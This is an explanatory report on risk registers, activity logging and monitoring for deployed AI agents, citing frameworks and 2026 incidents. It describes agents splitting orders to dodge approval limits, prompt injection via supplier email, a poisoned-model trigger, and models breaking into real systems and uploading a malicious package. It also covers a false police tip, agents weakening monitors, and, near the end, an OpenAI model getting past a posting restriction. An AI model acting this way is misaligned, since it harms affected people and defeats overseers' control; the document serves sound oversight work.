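People starting a risk register tend to list whatever has been in the news. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) offer a more systematic method, the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. Khoo and Foo work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The framework is meant for central teams that oversee many agents, and it traces each risk from an element of the system, through a failure mode, to a hazard.

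An element can be one of the four components of a single agent: its language model, tools, instructions or memory. It can also be one of three aspects of the system's design: how the agents connect, which roles and access rights they hold, and how well people can monitor and trace them. Or it can be a capability, a kind of action the system can carry out by itself. Khoo and colleagues list 13 capabilities, including delegating work to other agents, making business transactions, searching the internet, running code and managing files.

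They prefer capabilities to individual tools because many search tools do much the same thing, while one connection to the code-hosting service GitHub lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit new code. Rules for each tool would be too detailed and soon out of date, and it is hard to see who would keep them current at a company with as many tools as Stripe.

The framework lists three failure modes. In an agent failure, the agent performs badly, unreliably or against its purpose. In external manipulation, an outsider tricks the agent into departing from its intended behaviour. In a tool or resource malfunction, something the agent relies on breaks, is compromised by an attacker or is inadequate for the task. The framework also groups hazards into nine categories. Four concern security (data, applications, infrastructure and networks, and identity and access), and five concern safety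 (illegal activities, discriminatory or hateful content, other inappropriate content, harm to users, and the spread of false information).

Twenty elements, three failure modes and nine hazards give 540 combinations, many of which make no sense. A tool malfunction, for example, cannot really apply to instructions. Khoo and colleagues' published draft register contains 46 risks. Eighteen come from components and design, so they apply to nearly every agent, and the other 28 apply only to agents with the relevant capability.

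Suppose the head of purchasing applies the method to the purchasing agent. She tries each failure mode on the agent's ability to make business transactions. If the agent itself fails, it might split a large purchase into smaller orders. An outsider could get the same result with an email claiming that only orders under €5,000 qualify for next-day delivery. And if the approval check times out when the purchasing system is busy, a full-size order might go through unapproved.

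She should open three entries. Running totals would catch both kinds of splitting, but the evidence for one is in the agent's notes and the evidence for the other is in its incoming mail. Running totals wouldn't help with the faulty check, which should block orders whenever it can't respond.

The last step is to identify the hazard. When the agent splits an order, it uses spending authority that belongs to managers, so the nearest category is identity and access, which includes privilege escalation (gaining rights that nobody granted). In the framework's standard form, the entry becomes: "Splitting a purchase to stay below the approval limit" is a security risk (identity and access) arising from agent failure of the business transactions capability. No category covers plain financial loss, the obvious harm here, but the firm can add one because Khoo and colleagues offer the categories as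 an aid to finding risks.

Next, the firm rates the risk's impact and likelihood, each from 1 to 5. It also sets a threshold for each rating, and any risk that reaches both needs explicit safeguards. The draft register includes several suggested safeguards for transactions. One is to limit the agent to proposing orders and have a separate program execute them. That program could also keep the running totals.

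With these minimums, a one-point change in a rating can decide whether a risk needs a safeguard. Suppose the firm sets them at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and rates order-splitting at exactly 3 and 4. If the head of purchasing, who promised the board savings, had argued the likelihood down to 3, the risk would have needed no safeguard. This is another reason to have a second person agree the rating, and to keep risks below the minimums in the register, where somebody will review them, rather than delete them.

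Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical agents. The first compiles research from the web. It has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 reach the minimums and together call for 17 safeguards. The second builds and deploys simple web applications for people who can't program. It has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 reach the minimums, partly because it can do more and partly because its owner sets a lower minimum for likelihood. These figures are only illustrative, since the published register has 46 risks in all, fewer than the second agent's 48. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

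The method is weakest at finding risks that arise from a combination of elements. Khoo and colleagues count interactions between capabilities among the risks that commonly remain after an organisation has applied its safeguards. Order-splitting arises from such a combination, and the head of purchasing found it only because it happened to occur to her while considering how the agent might fail at transactions. Otherwise, she would have had to learn about it from the order records.

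### Risks that nobody has documented

Khoo and colleagues suggest cutting the combinations down to a usable number by keeping only the risks that academic research or industry case studies support. This saves review time. If each entry takes two hours a year to review, 46 entries take 92 hours, while all 540 combinations would take 1,080, more than half of a full-time post. Evidence also helps persuade developers, who will accept a safeguard more readily if they can see what it prevents. For example, when Khoo and colleagues rate the risk that the application-building agent deletes a database, they can point to a 2025 case in which a coding tool from Replit wiped a software firm's database. An entry without evidence is easy to dismiss, and a register with many such entries may lead people to dismiss the rest as well.

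NIST, by contrast, asks organisations under Measure 3.2 to consider how to track risks that they cannot yet measure. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) are firmer in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, a University of California, Berkeley profile that adapts NIST's framework to models that can serve many purposes. As one of their minimum expectations, they advise the profile's users to track important identified risks, such as attacks that poison a model's training data or objectives that its developers have specified wrongly, even without a way to measure them. They write mainly for developers of large models, but the advice applies just as well to deployers, who can usually measure even less.

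The main argument for leaving room for unforeseen risks is that research lags behind use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and found that rapid technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. They also consider methods for anticipating misuse immature, particularly where a system's abilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the other systems it works with. These differ between deployers, and researchers will probably never study one firm's particular mix of suppliers, approval limits and connected software. If every firm waited for a case study before recording a risk, none would record it until one of them had suffered the incident and published it.

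The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns evidence that a risk exists and the other concerns the ability to measure it. Data poisoning is consistent with both positions. Khoo and colleagues include poisoned models in their draft register, and they say each risk in it is backed by a real example or an academic study. Yet a deployer has no practical way to measure how likely its own model is to be poisoned.

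The firm needs somewhere to record things a reviewer has seen only once and can't explain. The evidence rule excludes these observations because there is no literature on them. Barrett and colleagues don't clearly include them either, because nobody can say yet whether they are important, or even risks. But any of them may be the first sign of the kind of risk that tracking is supposed to find. Khoo and colleagues themselves include regular review of logs for emergent issues among their fundamental safeguards, and those reviews will produce such observations.

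### A separate list for unexplained observations

A firm can leave room for unforeseen risks by keeping two lists. The main register holds risks with a stated cause and harm, and the firm can be strict about what enters it. The second list holds unexplained observations, and anyone may add one without rating it or proposing a cause. An observation needs only a description, a link to the activity log, an owner and an expiry date, perhaps 60 days later. By that date, the owner must explain and close it, move it to the register as a risk, or get somebody else to approve one extension.

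The expiry date keeps the second list short. If a firm's 40 agents together produce ten observations a month and each stays open for two months, about 20 are open at any time. Investigating ten new observations a month, at two hours each, takes 20 hours. Closed observations should remain searchable, because an oddity that nobody could explain in March may make sense when it happens again in July.

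Here are three invented entries for the purchasing agent:

| | Measured risk | Known but unmeasured risk | Unexplained observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Agent splits purchases to avoid the €5,000 approval | Poisoned training data has left a hidden trigger in the model, and a phrase in a catalogue sets off a flood of orders | On three nights, the agent read about 40 contracts unrelated to any request |
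| Possible harm | Spending that no manager approved | Up to €2 million of unwanted orders in one night | Unknown; perhaps disclosure of contract terms |
| Evidence | Order records for September: 9 of 1,400 requests | Published research; nothing in the firm's own logs | Activity log for 3, 9 and 17 September |
| Response | Approval limit applies to seven-day totals | Daily cap on the value of all orders | Agent may open only contracts that match a current request |
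| Warning sign | Several orders just under the limit | Sudden burst of orders | Another attempt to open unrelated contracts |
| Owner | Head of purchasing | Head of IT security | Reviewer who noticed it |
| Next date | Review on 1 December | Review on 1 December or at any model change | Expires on 16 November |

The observation already has a response, although nobody knows the cause. The reading could be explained by a fault in the search tool, a misleading note in the agent's memory, or a command hidden in a supplier's document. Restricting access to the archive takes little effort and helps in all three cases. If an observation could point to something severe, the firm should take a step like this at once, before the investigation finishes.

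If the owner finds that the search tool was retrying failed requests, she can move the fault to the register if it could cause harm, or close the observation if it couldn't. If she finds a note telling the agent to study contracts in advance, the observation becomes a risk with a known cause, and she can use the framework's method to describe it in terms of memory, agent failure and data.

Because observations need no permanent safeguard, an owner may record an awkward risk as an observation to avoid having to provide one. To prevent this, anything with a known cause and a known harm should go in the register. Owners may also let observations expire without looking at them. Any observation that is still unexplained when it expires should therefore go to the risk manager, because the behaviour isn't shown to be harmless just because 60 days have passed.

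### Scoring a rare, severe risk

Many registers score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity, then multiply the two scores. This method follows from NIST's definition of risk. The combined score is quick to produce and usually ranks frequent, moderate risks sensibly when there are good records of them.

Multiplying severity by likelihood ranks the hidden trigger too low. Suppose the trigger would make the agent place 400 orders of just under €5,000 in one night, costing about €2 million. The firm rates it 5 for severity and, because it has never happened there, 1 for likelihood, which gives a score of 5. Orders for the wrong stationery cost about €1,000 each and happen ten times a year. The firm rates them 2 for severity and 4 for likelihood, which gives a score of 8, so it deals with stationery first.

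Ranking the two risks by average yearly cost reverses their order. If the trigger fires once in 50 years, it costs an average of €40,000 a year, compared with €10,000 for the stationery. The score gets the order wrong because the numbers from 1 to 5 are ranks, not amounts. A severity of 5 counts two and a half times as much as a severity of 2, but here the loss is 2,000 times as large.

"Once in 50 years" is a guess. If the loss happened once in 5 years, the average cost would be €400,000 a year, and if it happened once in 500 years, the average would be €4,000. The firm has no records to help it choose between these figures. Even a million uneventful runs would help little, because runs without the trigger phrase don't show what the agent does when it reads the phrase. An average is also a poor guide for a small firm if a single €2 million loss would bankrupt it.

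Khoo and colleagues set separate minimums for impact and likelihood instead of multiplying the two, but their method can lose the same risk. For their research agent, they rate a compromised model at 3 for impact and 1 for likelihood, because the model comes from a trusted provider, and the risk drops out. Because this agent's minimum for likelihood is 4, a risk with the highest possible impact would also drop out if its likelihood were 3.

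Some specialists want more precise numbers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged the published safety policies of twelve AI companies by standards drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is that companies state the greatest risk they will accept as a severity multiplied by a probability, both in figures. All twelve scored zero on it. The criterion is reasonable in principle, because multiplying real quantities gives a meaningful result, unlike multiplying ranks. But engineers in those older industries have long records of how often parts fail. A firm with one purchasing agent and no incidents would have to invent the probability, and the result would look far more certain than it was.

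For a rare, severe risk, the firm should instead record the worst outcome that the agent's present permissions allow, and the chain of events that would lead to it. The hidden trigger leads to that outcome only if somebody has planted it in the model, somebody who knows the phrase gets it in front of the agent, the ordering tool accepts 400 orders in one night, and nobody notices in time to cancel them. The firm can't estimate how likely it is that somebody planted the trigger, but it has complete control over the ordering tool. A cap of €20,000 a day on all orders would reduce the cost of the worst night from €2 million to €20,000, however likely the trigger is.

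The entry should also record how soon anyone would notice the problem. Stelling and colleagues report that the chip company NVIDIA includes observability in its risk scores alongside likelihood and severity. Multiplying three ranks is no sounder than multiplying two, but asking about observability is still useful. If the bad orders start on a Friday night and nobody looks until Monday, the loss under the cap is €60,000.

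For likelihood, the owner can write "unknown" or give a range with the reasoning behind it. The register also needs a firm rule that nobody may remove an entry with a severe worst outcome just because it seems unlikely. A senior manager can still accept the risk that remains after the cap, in writing and until a stated date.

### How AI developers take in newly discovered risks

A deployer can cap its own orders, but it can't search someone else's model for a hidden trigger. It depends on the developer to do that, and to have a way to act on risks found after the model's release. The assessment by Stelling and colleagues, who work with SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, gives some indication of whether developers have one.

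One study examined frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish these frameworks, and twelve had done so. The assessors scored the versions available in October 2025 on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency across companies. In the study's revised 2026 version, total scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

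Two of the criteria concern the period after release. One is whether the company has a process for finding new kinds of risk, or new ways a known kind could cause harm. The other is whether it has a mechanism for incorporating what it finds into its risk management.

| Company | Finding new risks after release | Incorporating them |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 50% | 75% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | 10% | 10% |
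| Anthropic | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon, NVIDIA, xAI | 10% | 0% |
| Magic, Naver | 0% | 0% |

Meta did best because its framework allows for entirely new areas of risk and commits the company to designing new tests for threats that its work with experts reveals. The assessors criticise the trigger for this process, though, because it requires a model to be able to carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end. Meta could therefore miss a model that makes most of a harmful task easier. Cohere's framework describes continuous monitoring to identify risks, mostly security weaknesses, but no way for the findings to change its assessments.

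The overall ranking is a poor guide to how well companies incorporate new risks, because the score for this makes up only about 0.6% of the total under the study's weights. Anthropic could therefore come first overall with a score of 10% on it. The good result for G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, also needs some caution, because Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the company's framework.

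A company with a low score may still consider new risks, because the assessors read only the published frameworks. They acknowledge that a company may do more or less internally than it promises. They also scored whether a commitment exists, not whether it works. Companies have a reason to promise little, since a California law that Stelling and colleagues cite allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. But a deployer can plan only around what it can see, and most of these frameworks give it little reason to expect that reporting a new risk will change the developer's assessments.

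The companies keep revising their frameworks, and some revisions have made it harder to judge how they handle unforeseen risks. OpenAI's early draft included a dedicated effort to identify and add new categories of risk, which the later version lacks. Google DeepMind's second version listed evidence that its monitoring should use, including misuse incidents and updated studies of possible threats. The third version, of September 2025, mentions only "post-market monitoring" and allows the company to update its safety arguments if it considers this necessary. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, and explained at length why it had dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. The assessment's 10% therefore applies to a policy no longer in force, and a deployer that relies on Anthropic's models would have to check the new one itself.

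## Collecting records of what agents do in use

An entry in the risk register is only as reliable as the records it is based on. The firm in the example could count nine split purchases, and notice the agent opening unrelated contracts, because it had chosen to keep order records and an activity log. An organisation has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong, because it cannot log a run after it has finished.

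### Three kinds of post-deployment data

Some post-deployment data records which applications contain a model, which version and tools they have, how many runs they make and for what purposes. Developers and hosting companies hold most of this data. It can help measure how often incidents occur relative to the amount of use, and identify who else might be affected when a model version is found to be faulty.

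Application data covers what happens inside one product, such as an agent's instructions, steps, tool results and approvals. The deployer or the vendor that hosts the agent holds this data. Data on impacts and incidents describes the consequences for people and organisations, including leaked prices, wrong deliveries, complaints and near misses. Much of it is first held by people who have no access to the other two kinds of data.

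The nine split purchases show why a firm needs all three. The firm can use the number of requests to work out how common the problem is and the activity log to see how the agent came to split the orders, and it can ask the budget holders whether the unapproved spending did any damage. Someone usually has to bring the data together. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), cites research that found developers don't know how their models are used unless a deployer monitors the use and passes the information on.

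### What the activity log must hold

A good activity log lets someone who didn't observe an agent's run reconstruct it, since running the agent again may produce a different result. No official standard yet specifies what an agent's log should contain. MeriTalk reports that NIST is still planning how to adapt its log-management guidance to AI.

At the start of each run, the log should record the request and who made it, the full instructions in force, the model version and settings, the version and description of every tool, and any notes loaded from memory. For every step, it should record the time, the exact call the agent made, the complete result the agent read back, the identity the agent used, and any alert or block by a monitor. If a person approved the step, the log should include who did so, when, and what they saw on the screen.

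An agent's instructions are easy to leave out of its records because they seldom change. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up witness statement about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police through a public web form. It was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of testing, not for a customer. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. Without a copy of the instructions, an investigator couldn't tell whether the model had broken a rule against submitting forms or had never been given one.

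The identity recorded in the log has to be specific too. Saul (2026) lists execution roles, API keys, service accounts and delegation tokens among the identities that belong to an AI system. If the log recorded only "purchasing agent", responders would not know which of these to revoke.

Here is an invented run of the purchasing agent from July, before the firm applied its approval limit to running totals. The facilities agent has asked for 24 desks by Friday on behalf of an office manager. The log starts by listing the March version of the model, version 12 of the instructions and version 2.3 of the ordering tool.

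| Time | What the agent did | What it read back | Identity and approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:40 | Searched the catalogue | 24 desks at €400, total €9,600 | Own account |
| 09:03:05 | Opened an email from the supplier | "Only orders under €5,000 ship next day" | Own account |
| 09:03:31 | Read a memory note saved on 2 June | "Large orders wait days for approval" | Own account |
| 09:04:02 | Ordered 12 desks, €4,800 | Confirmed | Ordering key; no approval required |
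| 09:04:20 | Ordered 12 desks, €4,800 | Timed out | Ordering key; no approval required |
| 09:04:55 | Ordered 12 desks, €4,800 | Confirmed | Ordering key; no approval required |
| 09:05:10 | Told the facilities agent: "24 desks ordered" | Received | Own account |

If the log held only the orders, a reviewer would see three valid purchases from an approved supplier. The results the agent read suggest two reasons for the split, the email and the note. An investigator can rerun the task from 09:03 with one of them removed and see whether the agent still splits the order. The investigator can also use the date on the note to find the run that created it.

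The log doesn't show whether the first order went through. The agent treated the time-out as a failed order and tried again, but a time-out only means that no answer arrived.

### Why the receiving system's records matter

The supplier's system has three orders for 36 desks, worth €14,400, so the agent's message to the facilities agent was wrong. Nothing on the firm's side would have shown this before the delivery.

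Records of an agent's activity differ in reliability. The model's written reasoning and reports are its own account, and can be mistaken or misleading. The software around the model records the model's calls and their results, which is better evidence if the agent cannot alter it. The system that receives a call records what it received and how it responded.

An agent's written reasoning is worth keeping, but as a claim to check against its actions, as Anthropic learnt from three incidents it disclosed in July 2026. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Because the models kept referring to a simulation in their reasoning, Anthropic first concluded that they believed they were in one. In a later assessment, it regretted making such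 strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. When researchers reran parts of that test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* recommends the same treatment for any agent's account of its own actions. In this opinion piece, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga argues that logs should be kept out of the agent's reach because agents have weakened their own monitors before. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own incidents, but keeping logs where the agent can't write to them takes little effort.

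In Philadelphia, police could use records on the receiving end to confirm what the developer reported. Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* says that after meeting Anthropic's representatives, police found the original submission in the website's records and the resulting email in a spam folder. Those records couldn't have shown the cause, however, because the message looked to police like a tip from a member of the public. Similarly, if an agent acts with an employee's credentials, the receiving system will record the employee's name.

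A deployer can check the two sets of records against each other. Each month, for example, someone could pick 20 orders at random from the ordering system and try to reconstruct the runs that produced them. An order with no matching run suggests that the log has a gap or that an unregistered agent placed the order.

### Logging every run or only a sample

Complete logs often cost less to store than people expect. A busy agent that makes 1,000 runs a day, each with about 50 steps at 10 kilobytes a step, would produce 500 megabytes of logs a day, or about 180 gigabytes a year. If each step instead recorded a 500-kilobyte screenshot, the total would be around 9 terabytes a year, and storing logs for a large fleet of such agents could get expensive.

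A random sample is good enough for estimating common things, such as the average length of a run, but it will usually miss rare events. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 stored transcripts before its July disclosure. It later found a fourth incident, widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and found no others of similar severity. The four incidents comprised seven runs. If the company had kept only a random 1% of its transcripts, it would have had about a 7% chance of having any of those seven.

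Sampling also breaks up sequences that span several runs. If an agent places three partial orders in three separate runs and the firm keeps one run in ten, the firm will have records of all three in only one case in a thousand.

A sensible compromise is to log everything for agents that can make payments, place orders or write to people outside the firm. For agents that only read or draft, the firm can keep an outline of every run (times, tools and identities) and the full content of a random sample of runs. It should sample whole runs, because isolated steps reveal little, and the agent's owner shouldn't choose which ones.

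Keeping every record helps only if people know where the records are. Anthropic's first scan missed the fourth incident because it mistakenly left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator.

### How long to keep the logs

The Philadelphia case shows how a short retention period fails:

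| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the false tip | 0 |
| 17 August | A 30-day log of the run would expire | 30 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the tip | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 16 October | A 90-day log would expire | 90 |

If logs had been kept for only 30 days, the record of the run would have been deleted 42 days before Anthropic discovered the problem. Nobody could have looked up the instructions or checked whether the model had sent similar messages elsewhere. If the discovery depended on searching old logs, Anthropic might not have discovered the problem at all.

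An organisation affected by an agent's actions needs to keep its records for even longer, because it has to wait for someone to tell it about the incident. A 90-day retention period, which TechRadar calls typical, would have left the police nine days before their records were deleted. The article also reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach from May. These incidents, too, come from training and testing.

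A retention period should therefore cover the likely delay before discovery, the delay before notification and the time people take to act. One year would have been enough for all these cases, including Anthropic's fourth incident, which happened in January and came to light in August. But the known delays are biased towards short ones, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found yet, and an organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days is unlikely to discover older incidents.

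The longer a firm keeps logs, the more data a thief can steal in a breach. European data protection law also forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. Elsewhere, rules may set fixed retention periods, as a US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum does for federal agencies' system logs. A firm might keep full logs for a year for agents that can affect people outside the firm. For agents that only read data, it might delete the logs' content after 90 days and keep the outline.

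Firms need a way to suspend automatic deletion of an agent's records, and they should use it as soon as somebody suspects an incident and ask their suppliers to do the same. Logging can also stop without anyone noticing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the three agencies want operators to confirm that logging works before they restart agents after an incident.

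### Access and personal data

Even the short log about desks contains a supplier's email and an employee's request. A customer-service agent's log may contain details of illnesses, debts and addresses, and few people need to read all of this information.

Reviewers can usually work with codes in place of names. Someone investigating a particular incident can get the key that matches codes to names, and the software should record every use of the key. Owners may read their own agent's log but should not be able to change or delete it. Managers shouldn't use the logs to judge how hard their staff work, or staff may turn to unregistered agents.

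Replacing names doesn't make a log anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a research warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activities can identify its user even when the agent's identifier doesn't. They also cite a study of chatbot conversations in which automatic detectors of personal data mostly failed to catch sensitive sexual content. Firms that rely on such detectors should have people check a sample of the results.

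Removing more text from a log protects people better but destroys evidence. If the firm had stripped the contents of emails from its log, it would have lost the supplier's line about next-day delivery. It could instead log a fingerprint of each email, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. The email itself would stay in the mail archive under the archive's access rules. An investigator could then prove which email the agent had read, but only while the archive still held it. Passwords and keys should never appear in the log, because anyone who could read it could use them.

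Strict limits on access to records also slow investigations, because an engineer who can't see the conversation behind a complaint will take longer to find the fault. The firm should therefore decide in advance who can grant emergency access and for how long.

### Following an agent across several companies

The order for desks involved a facilities agent, a purchasing agent, a model hosted by its developer and a supplier's ordering system. When a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor may hold the record of the agent's steps while the deployer holds the record of their effects. Unless the records share a reference, an investigator has to match entries by time and amount, which won't work if the supplier received fifty similar orders in the same minute.

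The usual remedy is for the firm's software to give each run a unique number and attach it to every call, including any task that the agent hands to another agent. Each receiving system stores this number beside its own order or message number. An investigator can then ask the supplier for all records linked to the run and obtain all three orders, including the one that timed out. The companies also need to synchronise their clocks, or a reply may appear to precede the request.

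An identifying number doesn't prove who sent it, because any program can copy one, so it has to be tied to a credential that the receiver can verify. Rao and colleagues mention a proposal to add credentials for agents to OAuth 2.0, a common standard for authorising one service to use another. They describe agent identifiers as neither standardised nor mature, and note that users can easily remove hidden marks from AI-generated text. For now, a deployer can require its main suppliers to store run numbers, but it can't expect this of websites it has no arrangement with. The Philadelphia police had nothing in their records that connected the tip to an AI company.

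Contracts and privacy promises may still prevent companies from exchanging logs. Two companies can learn a lot by sharing only run numbers, times and outcomes, and asking for the content when these disagree.

### Reports from users, staff and outsiders

Some harmful actions look normal in a log. The email in which the purchasing agent disclosed a rival's price looked like any other negotiation until the supplier complained. People also notice consequences that appear after a run has ended, and problems where nobody is collecting logs.

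The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case, though it didn't involve an agent in customer use. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to confirm a failure involving a few contractors at data-labelling vendors. It happened on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback, which its February risk report had not considered a source of risk.

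Users, staff and outsiders need different ways to report problems. For users, a button beside the agent's answer works well if it attaches the run number automatically, because few people will write down what they were doing. Staff need a way to report that bypasses the agent's owner, and an assurance that they won't be blamed for the mistakes they report. They are also the most likely to report near misses, such as an order for 400 chairs that a warehouse clerk queried. Outsiders need a contact address in every message the agent sends and on the firm's website, since many have no account to log in to.

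The outsider who gives the warning may also be a developer at another company. TechRadar advises firms to make sure AI developers can find the right person to notify. If a warning arrives 81 days after the events it concerns and then sits in a general inbox for two weeks, a firm that keeps logs for 90 days will have deleted the relevant ones before anyone reads the warning.

Complaints are a poor measure of how often a problem occurs. An attendee at one of NIST's workshops predicted that most people would ignore automatic surveys or answer only if they were unhappy, and Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people won't report problems if it takes too much effort or they don't know they can. If one affected supplier in 50 complains, five complaints represent 250 cases. The firm should therefore use each complaint as a lead, search the logs for similar runs, and count those.

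### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026) is the broadest account so far of the problems people have with monitoring AI after deployment. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The report collects views and doesn't test any monitoring method. The organisers worked from notes, not recordings, and the literature review stopped in June 2025, before the incidents of 2026.

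From this material, Rao and colleagues derived six categories of monitoring. The last column adds examples for the purchasing agent:

| Category | What it covers | Possible record |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Results of weekly test tasks |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure | Time-outs and gaps in the log |
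| Human factors | How people interact with it, and whether it is transparent and of high quality | Approval times, complaints |
| Security | Where attackers or misusers could exploit it | Commands hidden in emails |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and rules | Purchases that bypassed approval |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | Share of spending that reaches small suppliers |

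An activity log helps most with the technical categories and provides little information about large-scale impacts. Human factors made up a larger share of workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues interpret as a sign that researchers may have neglected the subject.

Participants repeatedly complained about the lack of standards. They were unsure what to measure, which tools to trust and what to do when a monitor found an anomaly. Logs are scattered across systems and each company sees only part of what happens, which made this harder. Privacy limits what companies can collect and share.

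Cost and incentives also discourage this work. Participants said that monitoring long agent tasks and keeping people involved is expensive, and that qualified staff are hard to hire. Customers may not want to pay for monitoring, and companies gain little from publishing incidents that embarrass them. These comments don't show how common each problem is, because NIST invited people with an interest in the subject rather than surveying a representative sample.

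The report leaves open who should monitor, who should fix the problems they find, how to involve outside evaluators for longer than a single test, and how often to monitor. On the last point, one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Software can check the purchasing agent's running total at every order, but a person needs six minutes to read a run properly, so the firm has to choose which runs to read.

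## Finding harmful behaviour that nobody listed in advance

Monitors can help a firm choose which runs to read, but people build most of them to detect failures they already know about. The firm in the example began adding up orders over seven days only after it discovered that the purchasing agent was splitting them.

An AI model that reads the logs isn't limited to a list of rules, but it can still miss a kind of misconduct that nobody has described to it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a known fault in SWE-bench, a test in which coding agents repair real software. Some agents had searched the software's change history, found the official repair and copied it. When Zhong and colleagues showed one such search to Claude Opus 4.6, it described the search as a routine step. It identified the problem only after reading a report of the fault. This is a single example,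 and other models may do better, but a deployer can't assume that they will.

### Fixed rules and classifiers

A fixed rule raises an alert when a condition somebody has written down is met, such as one requester placing more than €5,000 of orders with one supplier within a week. Rules take little enough compute to run on every step, and an investigator can see exactly why one raised an alert. They also help keep old faults from returning. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report from the company Rival, describes a system in which engineers turn each bug they have understood into a permanent check on later runs.

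Some rules catch unforeseen problems because they check for symptoms. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and for steps that fail repeatedly. A limit on how many contracts an agent may open in one night would have flagged the purchasing agent's unexplained reading, whatever the cause, but it would miss an agent that opened one wrong contract.

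A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort text or actions into categories. It can handle wording that no rule anticipated, but it can only learn the categories that people chose to label. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) examined the classifiers that Anthropic used on ordinary chat conversations and found that they often missed sexually explicit material that users asked to have translated. They also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with job applications, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a sword does.

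Automatic detection misses a lot even in well-instrumented services. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Yan and colleagues (2025) that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in cloud services for generative AI. Those services were not specifically agents, and an agent's mistakes may be harder to detect than a service failure.

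### AI models that review whole runs

An AI model can also act as a monitor by reading a whole run and judging whether the steps together go beyond what the user asked for. It can therefore catch steps that are harmless individually but harmful together, such as an order split into several smaller ones.

Anthropic uses a version of this method for agents that operate a computer. One model summarises the activity, and the monitor checks the summaries for a list of possible harms. Anthropic also instructs the monitor to flag overtly harmful use that isn't on the list, and people review what it flags. This could miss order-splitting, which looks like ordinary purchasing unless the monitor knows about the approval limit. A deployer should therefore give the monitor the agent's written limits as well as the log.

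Such monitors have had modest results in tests. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested whether AI monitors could recognise unsafe behaviour by agents working on a real computer. In the paper's first version, their average accuracy was 72%, and summarising the activity in stages improved it by at most 4%. Newer models may well do better. The agents in this benchmark were carrying out harmful requests, so the results don't show how well a monitor would detect an agent that went wrong during an innocent task.

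Reviewing every run also costs money, and Dar argues that having a language model read everything is too expensive at production volumes. He has an interest in this claim because he is describing a cheaper alternative that his company built, but the cost does grow with every step an agent takes.

A reviewing model can also check only what the log contains. If an agent writes a small script and runs it, the log may show that the script started but not what it did. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that captures these actions by observing programs from outside the agent. Rao and colleagues note that some AI systems seem to behave differently when they recognise that someone is monitoring them. A lack of alerts therefore doesn't prove that an agent is behaving well.

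### How OpenAI suspended and restored a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company found failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model trained to work alone for very long periods. The failures all occurred during internal use and testing.

The model kept trying where earlier models had given up. During one internal evaluation, it was instructed to post its results only to an internal channel. It spent about an hour getting past a restriction meant to prevent it from posting them publicly, then also published them on a public website. In another case, it tried to obtain private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself, and continued after a security check blocked it. Like Koch, OpenAI concludes that checking each step separately isn't enough.

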